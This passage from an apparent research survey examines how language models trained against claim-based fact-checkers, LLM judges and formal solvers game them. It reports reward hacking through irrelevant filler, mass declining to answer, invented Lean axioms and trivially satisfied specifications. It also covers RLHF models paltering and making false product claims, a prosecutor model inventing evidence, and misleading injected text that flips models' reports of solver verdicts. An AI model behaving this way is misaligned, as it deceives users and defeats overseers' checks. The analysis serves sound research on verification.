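
Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for a method that scores new answers throughout training. By running its steps in parallel, they cut this to less than five seconds. The reward for an answer was

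F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W,

where F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. W is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. Answers in the wrong format got −1.

The relevance term was a response to reward hacking in early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Suppose an honest attempt makes ten claims about Wildes, six of them supported. Its first term is 6/11, or about 0.55. An answer with one correct claim about him and 20 correct claims about immigration law gets 21/22, or about 0.95.

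Chen and colleagues trained several versions with different weights and tested them on six sets of questions. They measured the win rate by having GPT-4o compare each version's answers with those of the untrained model.

| Terms in the reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
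| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4o, was below 50%. Rewarding detail as well improved both factual measures but lowered the win rate again. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points.

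The answers did not become shorter under the precision-only reward, probably because the reward adds 1 to the denominator. An answer with a single supported claim gets 1/2, while one with 30 supported claims gets 30/31. The added 1 removes the incentive to write one safe sentence but strengthens the incentive to add filler.

The relevance term works because the judge reads the whole answer, so the reward no longer depends on the claims alone. But the term is small enough that adding irrelevant claims can still raise the reward. If 10 of an answer's 15 claims have support, the first term is 10/16, or 0.625. Ten correct but irrelevant claims would raise it to 20/26, or 0.769. That gain of 0.144 exceeds the 0.1 that the answer could lose if the judge no longer preferred it. The term also rewards whatever else the judge prefers. A judge that prefers confident writing would push the model toward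 it, as the users in the drug D example did.

No people rated these answers, so the evidence on relevance comes entirely from language models. The judge in training was a small Llama model and the judge in the final test was GPT-4o, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to satisfy one judge. The factual scores in training and testing also came from different models, but both followed VeriScore's procedure, so a way of exploiting that procedure would probably work in both.

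### Brevity and a checklist of facts

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding precision alone can make answers less complete. For one version of its 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the only factual reward was the average truthfulness of the claims, as estimated by a small model, with no 1 in the denominator. On LongWiki, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall, measured against a target of 32 supported claims, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. Recall did not fall by this measure on the other two question sets, but the judge preferred the trained model's answers in only 36.8% and 15.3% of comparisons there. The reward also included a length penalty, which may have contributed to the loss of completeness.

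To fix this, they made a checklist of facts for each question. They sampled eight answers from the untrained model, extracted the claims, and kept the important ones that Wikipedia supported. During training, the model earned points for covering these facts and lost points for contradicting them. With both the checklist and the truthfulness reward, LongWiki recall was 0.681 and precision was 55.2%, both higher than before training. The win rates on the other two sets rose to 94.6% and 65.5%.

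A checklist gives credit for facts about immigration law only if they belong in the answer, so it reduces the reward for filler without needing a judge. But Li and colleagues built theirs from eight samples of the model's own output, so the checklist gives no credit for a relevant fact missing from all eight. It also compares facts one by one, so two answers with the same claims still get the same factual score.

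### A reproduction of five training methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published their attempt to reproduce five methods of training models to be more factual. One was the method of Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO score the claims in long answers, while KnowRL and FAITH mainly score short answers to factual questions. Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setting, then applied all five to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested the resulting models on the same questions.

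The table gives results for 490 biographies. The relevance filter is a language model that removes claims that do not address the prompt. F1 uses a target of 20 supported claims.

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
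| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

No method was substantially better than the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision, but it answered biography requests with about three words. FactGRPO raised F1 on relevant claims by 0.017, which was statistically significant but much smaller than the improvement Chen and colleagues had reported.

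Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and the average reward rose with their number. The score therefore rewards filler, but this does not show that training produced it. Among the methods that wrote long answers, the share of biographies with such claims ranged from 36% to 46%, so FactGRPO was at the low end. The untrained model wrote about 1.4 such claims per biography, compared with 1.1 for FactGRPO. These figures may also be too high, because when two of the researchers checked claims that the relevance filter had removed, only 55% were actually irrelevant.

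FAITH's short answers have a similar explanation. Before reinforcement learning, FAITH trained the model to imitate brief answers to factual questions, which cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. The average stayed at 3 after reinforcement learning, so the reward did not correct the problem.

KnowRL gives clearer evidence of a reward that encourages the wrong behavior. Its correctness reward was 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of the questions. A fifth run, which used a lower learning rate and began with supervised training, avoided this.

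In an independent test on 500 difficult questions, the model that KnowRL's developers had released declined to answer 93.0%, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. Correct answers fell from nine to two, but reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the formula leaves out questions that the model declines.

The reproduction is weaker evidence about how well the methods work at full scale. It trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole model, and it ran each method once on the common model, except FactGRPO, which it ran twice. The first FactGRPO run left out the relevance term by mistake, but the second included it and gave almost the same results. FactGRPO trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number. In the test closest to the original one, its precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of general questions, compared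 with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5 points. Longer training might have produced more of the published gain, more filler, or both.

One of the released models, FactAlign's own version, did show a real improvement. It made about as many claims as the model it started from, but 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. Training on claims can therefore make answers more accurate without making them shorter.

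The human check also showed that VeriScore's rejections were less reliable than its acceptances. Among claims on which the two researchers agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A true statement that is hard to find online often gets the same verdict as a false one. Training on these verdicts may therefore teach a model to prefer facts that are easy to look up.

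### Training against checkers with known flaws

In these studies, nobody knows the true quality of each answer, so it is hard to tell how much harm a flawed score does. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a narrow task in which software can calculate the true quality. They generated access policies that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. A model had to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, software can determine exactly which features mattered and give each explanation a true score, which reaches 1 if the model names exactly those features.

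They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, using either the true score or a deliberately flawed version of it. The average true score before this training was 0.73. Where two figures appear together, they come from separate runs.

| Score used in training | True score afterward |
|---|---|
| True score | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Rewards any set of features that is enough to fix the decision | 0.67 and 0.64 |
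| Rewards naming the features that mattered, with no penalty for extras | 0.69 |
| Checks only whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature with a probability of 5% | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature with a probability of 15% | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Misreads each feature with a probability of 30% | 0.64 |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.84 and 0.81 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.88 and 0.84 |
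| Has a language model identify the named features | 0.87 |

The two scores had no penalty for extra features, so the model kept adding them to its explanations. In one case, it named eight features when only three mattered. In the first run with the score that rewards any sufficient set, the flawed score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. The padding closely resembles the filler in Leon Wildes's biography.

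The random misreadings only crudely simulate extraction errors. At 5% per feature they did little damage, but at 15% and 30% the model ended up worse than it had started. Even the 5% result is weak evidence about a real extractor, because random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit. If an extractor regularly drops "may", the model can learn to exploit that error.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the flawed scores before training by comparing pairs of explanations. *Selection error* is the probability that a score ranks the worse explanation higher, with a tie counting as half. The score that checked only the decision had a selection error of 50.4%, about chance. The one that rewarded any sufficient set had 20.8%, and the language model had 9.0% in a similar test. In the main experiment, selection error combined with the share of training steps that gave the model any signal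 predicted the damage fairly well. At the same selection error, scores that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as scores that underrated them.

By this definition, a claim-based score has a selection error of exactly 50% on any pair of texts that differ in quality but have the same claims, since every such pair is a tie. Before training, a developer could test pairs that differ in quality, such as a hedged and an unhedged sentence, or a story with its events in the right and the wrong order, and count how often the extractor returns the same list for both. VeriScore also gives full credit for irrelevant claims, so it overrates padded answers even if it is too strict about which claims are true.

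The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In the main experiment, training on the score that rewarded any sufficient set did about 0.22 points of damage relative to training on the true score. In ten further runs with other software, settings and a second model, the damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, and three of the ten results could be due to chance. Larger models might find more or fewer ways to exploit the score. The task used here, naming features from a list of ten, also leaves much less room for invention than writing a biography.

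### Revising an answer until a checker approves it

An answer can adapt to a checker without any training. Bayless and colleagues tested this on the 522 question-answer pairs they had used to evaluate ARc, their policy checker. When a checker rejected an answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 revised it using the checker's feedback, up to ten times. They repeated this with several checkers and had the other checkers judge the final answers.

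In the table, the panel is three language model judgments that must all agree, and FACTS is a judge that examines an answer piece by piece. The rejection rates follow from the soundness figures Bayless and colleagues report. The last column covers 14 questions that people marked as unanswerable from the document.

| Checker that guided the revisions | Approved at first | Approved after revisions | Of those, rejected by ARc | Rejected by the panel | Rejected by FACTS | Unanswerable questions approved |
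|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 10.5% | 23.6% | – | 43% | 26% | 1 of 14 |
| Panel | 23.8% | 77.6% | 87% | – | 11% | 9 of 14 |
| One judge | 42.0% | 99.8% | 90% | 44% | 19% | 14 of 14 |
| FACTS | 38.7% | 100% | 90% | 46% | – | 14 of 14 |

The single judge and FACTS ended up approving nearly everything, including an answer to every question that had no answer. A checker's approval is therefore much weaker evidence after repeated revisions than on a first attempt. If a wrong answer had a 2.5% chance of approval at each check, which was ARc's false-positive rate in the main test, and the 11 checks were independent, it would have a 24% chance of passing at least once. At the panel's rate of 5%, the chance would be 43%. When revisions follow the checker's feedback, the chance could be lower if they fix the answer, or higher if they change only its wording.

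Bayless and colleagues point out that ARc had the highest soundness in these comparisons, but soundness favors checkers that approve few answers. The panel rejected the revised answers that ARc approved about as often as it rejected answers revised for the single judge or for FACTS.

An answer that another checker rejects may still be correct, since both ARc and the panel reject many correct answers. The unanswerable questions are better evidence because people labeled them. ARc did best on these, although 14 questions are too few to estimate its error rate.

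Some revisions were probably real improvements. In a separate test on six businesses' policies, three rounds of ARc's feedback raised the share of answers it classified as valid from 10.8% to 43.9%. Most of the gain came from answers that had left out a condition. For drug D, ARc could return the case of a mother with kidney disease, and the model could revise its advice to "She can take it safely if she has neither heart disease nor kidney disease," which is more accurate and more useful. But a model could also add so many conditions that the advice, though valid, no longer helps the user decide.

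### Hedging, implied meaning and order

These experiments show that a claim-based score can reward short, padded or irrelevant answers, and that some models learn to write them. It is less clear whether such training also leads models to hedge strategically, imply things they do not state, or rearrange events. The formal argument allows all three, but only when some other pressure favors them or they also change the list of claims.

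If the extractor skips speculation, a precision score alone can encourage strategic hedging. Adding a claim with a 40% chance of support to an answer with 70% precision would lower the answer's expected precision. A generator trained against Claimify, for example, might add "could" to such a claim to keep it from being scored. The hedge can be honest, because a model should hedge a claim it doubts. It becomes a problem if it does not reflect the model's confidence, or if readers ignore it and act on an unchecked claim. Testing whether training has this effect would require comparing the number of hedges, and the accuracy of the hedged statements, before and after training. Chen and colleagues' factual scores do not measure either.

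The best evidence on implied meaning comes from training that did not use claims. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama models that had learned to please users through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its main test, an assistant in a simulated shop helps a user who can see only the products' prices. The user asks for a particular feature, and the assistant's information about the cheapest product confirms the feature, rules it out, or does not mention it.

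| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The models apparently retained the facts. When Liang and colleagues asked them multiple-choice questions about the product, the models' answers had changed much less than their statements to users.

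Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, also became more common. In the assistant's replies, as labeled by a language model, paltering rose by 57.8%, claims without evidence by 55.6%, and vague qualifiers such as "many experts say" by 26.8%. On two other sets of prompts, paltering rose by only 7.9% and 4.1%. Other things being equal, a reply that paltered lowered the benefit users got from their purchase by about 0.49 points before training and 0.89 after, when paltering was the most harmful of the behaviors measured.

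The labels are uncertain because human raters barely agreed on which replies were misleading. The language model matched the majority of raters in 70% to 90% of cases. The figures for false claims about a product's features do not have this problem, since the correct answers were known in advance.

These results show that the pressure to please users can favor misleading truths, as the formal argument requires of h. They do not show that a claim-based score would turn lies into misleading truths. This training did not penalize false statements, so the models had no incentive to replace lies with misleading truths, and they made many more false statements.

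*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a test by combining a reward for persuasion with a check on claims. The model being trained played a prosecutor in trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and another played a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, and its reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. With a skeptical juror, 100 steps of training increased invented facts from about one per trial to more than six.

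Wei and colleagues then added a penalty of 0.3 points for each forbidden tactic that a language model found in the arguments. The language model checked for invented facts by listing the prosecutor's factual claims and looking for any that were not in the evidence. After 200 steps, the use of forbidden tactics was about 55% lower than at the start. Most of the reduction was in coercion, such as telling the juror what to believe, while false and distorted evidence was harder to reduce. This may be partly because the penalty for invented facts was the same for one as for six, so an argument that already contained one could include more without further penalty.

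Teaching the models to recognize fabricated evidence made their accuracy nearly perfect, but without the penalty they used about as many forbidden tactics as before. A model that can verify claims may still make false ones if they earn more reward.

The study does not show whether the penalty led prosecutors to mislead more with true statements. Prosecutors in the game could choose which evidence to present, and acceptable tactics included framing and appeals to the juror's existing beliefs. A prosecutor that stopped inventing witnesses but started omitting all evidence that favored the defendant would have counted as an improvement.

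The evidence on reordering is weaker still. MontageLie showed that claim-by-claim checkers miss a false order of events, but it used texts whose events had been deliberately shuffled. Rewarding a model only for factual precision gives it no incentive to reorder events. It might do so if it were also rewarded for, say, telling a more dramatic story or making a customer's complaint look unreasonable.

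Researchers could test the formal argument directly by training one copy of a model on user satisfaction alone and another on user satisfaction plus a claim-based score, then comparing how often each copy makes false claims, palters, hedges and changes the order of events. If the argument describes real training well, the second copy should make fewer false claims but keep any misleading wording that pleases users and leaves the list of claims unchanged. If the second copy also paltered more than the first, that would be evidence that the score had redirected the deception rather than only failed to stop it.

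## Letting the model write the formal claims itself

A checker needs an extractor because the generator writes prose first. In some systems, the generator instead starts by writing its claims as formulas or a structured list. Software checks them, and a model or a fixed template turns the claims that pass into prose.

For the question about drug D, the generator would write ¬HeartDisease(mother) as a premise and propose Safe(mother) as the conclusion. A solver with the leaflet's rule would return a counterexample, a mother with kidney disease, and the advice in sentence (4) would not reach the user. No extractor could drop the inference marked by "so", because the solver can use a reason only if the generator states it as a formula.

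| Possible error | Extracting claims from finished prose | Writing the claims first |
|---|---|---|
| A claim in the answer escapes the check | The extractor can skip it | The final wording can add it |
| A hedge disappears | The extractor can drop it | The generator can leave it out, or the language may have no symbol for it |
| The formulas misstate the question or the rules | Possible | Still possible |
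| The answer differs from what the solver proved | The translation of the answer can be wrong | The final wording can be wrong |

The third row remains because people still write their questions and rules in ordinary language. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean and checks them. The system marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments about a scenario, shows users the exact formal version of any fact or rule they describe before adding it. A second model call can warn that the formula does not match the request, but it cannot block the change. This setup mainly protects users who can read the notation.

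### Whether models bend formulas to get a proof

A model that writes both the formulas and the proof could choose formulas that make the proof easy. Kim and colleagues call this *formalization gaming*, which they define as an unfaithful translation that lets a proof compile when a faithful translation would not. The definition depends only on the result, so applying it doesn't require judging what the model intended.

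They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from the Multi-LogiEval dataset, running each problem three times. In *one-pass generation*, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. In one version, it chose its own answer. In the other two, it had to prove a given answer or report failure, and they tested each problem with both "true" and "false" as the given answer. One of these two versions also included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Unless the premises contradict each other, a faithful translation can support only one of the two answers.

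In *two-stage generation*, a first call wrote only the axioms and the theorem, and a second call received them with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. The table shows results for FOLIO. The last column counts runs in which the correct answer was "uncertain" but the model proved "true" or "false", out of 207.

| Model | Generation | Accuracy | Correct among "true" and "false" answers | "Uncertain" problems given a definite answer |
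|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | One pass, free choice | 85.3% | 93.8% | 13 |
| GPT-5 | Two stages | 69.9% | 70.5% | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One pass, free choice | 86.6% | 93.9% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two stages | 76.4% | 78.2% | 55 |

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in one pass. When told to prove a wrong answer, the models usually reported failure. On FOLIO, they proved both directions for 7 to 11 problems in each condition, and for at most four when problems with faulty data are excluded. The hint may have had some effect. With it, 17 of the 49 wrong answers classified by the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rested on unfaithful formulas, compared with 12 of 75 without it.

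With two stages, GPT-5 invented axioms in 107 of 909 runs, despite the instruction to change nothing. Of the 105 cases the judge classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself in 59, a piece of common knowledge in 17, and baseless in 13. In another 12, it contradicted the other axioms, which lets Lean prove anything. GPT-5 seems to have invented axioms mostly after attempts without them failed. On problems where it invented axioms in some runs but not others, it averaged 2.06 attempts in the runs with invented axioms and 1.31 in the rest.

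Software can easily prevent this failure by comparing the two stages and rejecting any proof that uses a new axiom. DeepSeek-R1's errors are harder to catch. It invented only one axiom, but it mistranslated premises in the first stage, when there was no earlier version to compare them with. The judge missed one such error, in the problem about Olympic medals.

The judge also missed an error in one-pass generation, where DeepSeek-R1 translated a conclusion about a design *by* Max as one about a design that Max *adores*. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and found six missed errors and some false alarms. The judge mainly examined wrong answers, problems proved in both directions and changes between stages. It saw only a sample of the correct answers, so a mistranslation that happened to give the right answer would usually go unnoticed. The finding for one-pass generation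 is therefore better evidence against blatant gaming than against subtle mistranslation.

### What changes when training rewards a proof

Kim and colleagues used the models as released and did not train them against Lean. Training can produce much cruder gaming. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate mathematical problems into Lean, rewarding only statements that compiled and that a language model judged consistent with the problem. When they rewarded only compiling, the model learned to give the same irrelevant statement for every problem. All of its statements compiled and none matched the problem. When they rewarded only the judge's approval, the model copied English from the problem into its output. The judge accepted 75% of these outputs, but almost none compiled.

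With both halves, the share of statements passing both checks on ProofNet, a set of university-level problems, rose from 4.0% to 26.2%. To look for gaming, Huang and colleagues reviewed samples of statements that compiled. People accepted 38.8% of the trained model's statements, and a judge accepted 50.4%. For an existing translation model without this training, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The gap between people and the judge was about the same for both models, so the training had probably not taught the model to fool judges in general. But a different judge had supplied most of the training reward, so the comparison could miss tricks specific to that judge. People also rejected more than a fifth of the statements the judge accepted.

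Program verification has similar problems. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), some specifications were so weak that a program returning a constant satisfied them, and the model learned to write such programs. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write the specifications themselves, gives no reward for empty ones such as "ensures true". *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports severe reward hacking when a model could edit the formal context around the theorem it had to prove. A stricter check of that context largely stopped the reward hacking.

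A chatbot trained to earn a verdict of "valid" would have the same opportunity if it wrote its own premises, for example that the user's mother has no kidney disease. In such training, the premises would need to come from a source the chatbot cannot edit, such as the user's statements or a company's records.

### Training a model to work with a solver

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen models to answer questions by writing programs for the solver Z3. The model writes a program, reads the result or error message, revises the program if necessary and then submits an answer.

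To create training data, a teacher model attempted each problem several times without seeing the answer. Software kept the attempts that had a correct answer and included a program that ran, was not trivial and was *grounded*, meaning that it represented the content of the problem. The Qwen models first learned to imitate the kept attempts, then to prefer them to failed attempts and to attempts that reached the right answer with weak formal support.

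The models answered each of 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks four times:

| Model size (parameters) | Correct per attempt, before and after | All four attempts correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 85.6% → 97.0% | 64.1% → 91.7% |
| 9 billion | 94.8% → 97.7% | 85.8% → 93.4% |
| 27 billion | 99.1% → 99.5% | 97.7% → 98.6% |

The smallest model became much more consistent, which matters because a checker should not change its verdict from one run to the next. It also needed 2.5 solver calls per attempt instead of 4.1, and the share of calls that ended in an error fell from 41% to 19%. However, the trained 4-billion-parameter model was right in only 60.3% of attempts on five difficult held-out benchmarks.

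Ganguly and colleagues also tested which parts of the training data mattered, using versions of the small model trained only to imitate attempts. On the difficult benchmarks, the version trained on the full attempts got all four answers right for 40.9% of problems. Training on the final answers alone reduced this to 12.6%, so practice with the solver helped. Removing the requirements that programs be grounded and nontrivial reduced it only to 40.3%. Those requirements may still have made the formulas more faithful, but accuracy on final answers does not measure that.

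Several of the 37 benchmarks test general knowledge, so the model has to supply facts as premises. The solver can confirm that an answer follows from those facts, but not that they are true. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic check can certify that a formula preserves the meaning of the text, and they call their measures of grounding proxies. Most tasks have no reference formula to compare against, and even when one exists, no procedure can decide in every case whether two first-order formulas are equivalent.

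### Claims with a confidence and a cost

A generator can also list its claims in plain English, which avoids formulas but still gives the checker separate statements to judge. Liu and Wang's model does this and attaches a confidence to each claim. In the last stage of its training, the reward for a list of N claims was

Σ (zₖ − ε), summed over the N claims,

where zₖ is 1 if claim k is correct and 0 if not, and ε is a fixed cost per claim, set at 0.6. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct is above 60%. Unlike with factual precision, this threshold does not depend on how accurate the rest of the answer is. The cost has to stay below 1. At ε = 1, a correct claim earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so the best list would be empty. Liu and Wang found that the model indeed became too cautious at that setting.

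A list also had to pass tests of relevance, verifiability and agreement with the model's reasoning, or it scored −1. When the finished system answers a question, it discards claims with a confidence below 0.8 and uses a further prompt to turn the rest into prose.

VeriScore's verifier judged these lists directly, with no extraction. This removes one source of error but complicates the comparison with other models, whose claims VeriScore had to extract from prose. Some of the measured improvement could come from how the trained model divides and words its claims. Wording can change a claim's confidence a lot. In the training prompt's worked example about the Haymarket riot of 1886, the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before gets a confidence of 0.4, and the claim that they killed several gets 0.95. Preferring the vaguer claim is honest here, but a vague claim earns the same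 reward as a precise one, so the reward could encourage vagueness elsewhere.

The same example shows how prose can differ from the claims it is based on. One listed claim is that the riot was part of the labor movement's struggle for an eight-hour workday. The hand-written answer calls the riot "a landmark in the history of the international labor movement" and attaches that claim's confidence of 0.98. The instructions forbid adding information, yet even this demonstration does so. Liu and Wang measured accuracy on the lists, so their figures would not reflect such additions.

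### From the verdict back to prose

In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) studied this last step, which they call *narration*, for solver verdicts. A solver's proof covers the formula and the verdict, but not the sentence in which a model reports the verdict to the user. That sentence can be wrong even when the verdict is right, and they call this possibility the *narration gap*.

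They constructed logical formulas with known answers, had Z3 decide them and confirmed each verdict with a second method. Five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters then reported the results. Without interference, four made no mistakes, and Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong conclusion in 4 of 240 cases.

Huang and Deng then added misleading text to what the model read, either inside the formula or in a note beside the verdict. This simulates an attacker who controls a document the system retrieves.

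| Condition | Wrong conclusions |
|---|---|
| Misleading text, ordinary prompt | 61% (295 of 480) |
| Misleading text, prompt warning the model not to trust it | 14% (68 of 480) |
| Text written to counter the warning | 22% and 43%, for two versions |

With the ordinary prompt, the rate ranged from 28% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model. In 57% of the wrong reports, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then told the user the opposite. A monitor that only compared the quoted verdict with the real one would miss all of these errors.

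Huang and Deng recommend that software write the conclusion instead of the model. To catch every wrong conclusion, a monitor has to compute the answer that the solver's verdict implies and compare it with what the model wrote. Software that can compute this answer can also print it, so the system may as well do that. The conclusion is then always right, provided that the formula is faithful to the question.

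The models were small, and current leading models might resist the misleading text better. The questions also had yes-or-no answers, which are easier to report than a complicated formal object is to describe, even without an attacker. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, had models explain 587 cloud access policies in English, then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. The best reasoning model produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time and the worst 36.0%. Some of these errors may have come from the rebuilding rather than the explanations. But explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were very similar for all the reasoning models, which suggests that similar wording is poor evidence that the policies are equivalent.

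### Template wording and free wording

Printing ρ(v) requires a *template*, a fixed sentence with gaps that software fills in. For drug D, the template might read, "The prescribing rules do not establish that [your mother] can take [drug D] safely. They leave open the case in which she has [kidney disease]." People can check each template once, and no model can then change its meaning.

Templates also limit what a model can gain from flattering or misleading wording. If a template writes the text, two answers with the same claims are identical, so pressure to please users can't change how those claims are worded. The model can still mislead through its choice of claims.

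The disadvantage is stiff, repetitive prose. In *Pitwall*, Santillana (2026) tried to get more natural wording for Formula 1 briefings in three languages. The system keeps a record of the race, including positions, gaps and tyres, and a language model describes it. A verifier extracts ten types of claim from the text and checks each claim against the record. Santillana also used the verifier to select training examples. GPT-4o wrote each briefing, and a template replaced any that still failed after two retries. GPT-4o wrote 81.9% of the 3,045 examples, and the rest came from the template.

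Free wording therefore makes claim extraction necessary again. Santillana's first extractor looked for the phrasings used in the templates. In free texts that each made 4 to 15 checkable claims, it found between zero and two, so a briefing could get a perfect score from a single claim. An extractor based on a language model found 8 to 15 claims per text. Extraction is easier in such a system than for an ordinary chatbot because the kinds of claim are known in advance, but the extractor can still miss an invented claim. The rule for training examples also required only that no claim *contradict* the record, so a claim that the record neither confirmed nor contradicted might pass.

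The training made the briefings richer, but when the record contained little information, three of the four base models that Santillana trained invented drivers, gaps or tyres. All four were trained on the same filtered examples, so filtering alone was not enough to prevent a model from inventing details.

Vatsa and colleagues found a compromise for access policies. Their software first derives an exact pattern that matches everything a policy allows. For one short policy, the pattern ran to more than 4,000 characters. A language model then simplifies it, and the software measures the overlap between the set A that the exact pattern matches and the set B that the simplified one matches:

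similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If the similarity is below a threshold, the user sees the exact pattern instead. With the better of two methods, the simplified pattern matched exactly for 497 of 546 Amazon policies and had almost no overlap for 27. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change from 39% to 93%. Any threshold below 1 allows some difference, though, and even one wrongly permitted file might matter. The method also depends on the simplified version being a formal pattern, because software has no comparable way to measure the overlap between a formula and an English sentence.

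### What the formal language cannot express

An answer built only from checked formulas can contain only what the formal language has symbols for. The prescribing rules for drug D have symbols for diseases and safety, but probably none for what two trials suggest or why a company stopped one of them. A template answer would correct the bad advice in sentence (4) and omit sentences (1) to (3). The user would learn what the rules allow but not how strong the evidence for the drug is.

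When an extractor misses those sentences, the user still reads them and may assume that the checker approved them. Leaving them out of the output avoids that mistake but can also mislead. If the mother had neither disease, "The prescribing rules allow drug D" would be correct, but a user who later learned of the stopped trial might reasonably feel deceived.

Developers can add symbols, but each one needs a template, and someone has to check it. Gaps in the vocabulary can also produce wrong verdicts. Santillana's verifier originally lacked the names of three tyre types used from 2018 to 2021, so it marked true statements about them as contradicted.

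A mixed answer loses less, because software could print the conclusion and its conditions from a template while a model adds background in free prose, visibly marked as unchecked. *ABDA-NL* is somewhat similar. Its engine computes what follows from the facts and rules, and a model explains the result and answers questions. The system shows excerpts from the documents beside the answer. The free prose would still need an evidence checker, which would face all the difficulties of extraction, and the prose could contradict the templated part if the model had read misleading text.

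How much of an answer the restriction leaves unchecked depends on the question. A customer asking about a refund may need only the decision and the condition it depends on, and a company's rules usually have symbols for both. Someone deciding whether a parent should take a drug also needs to know how good the trials were and what remains uncertain, and most of that would have to go in the unchecked part.
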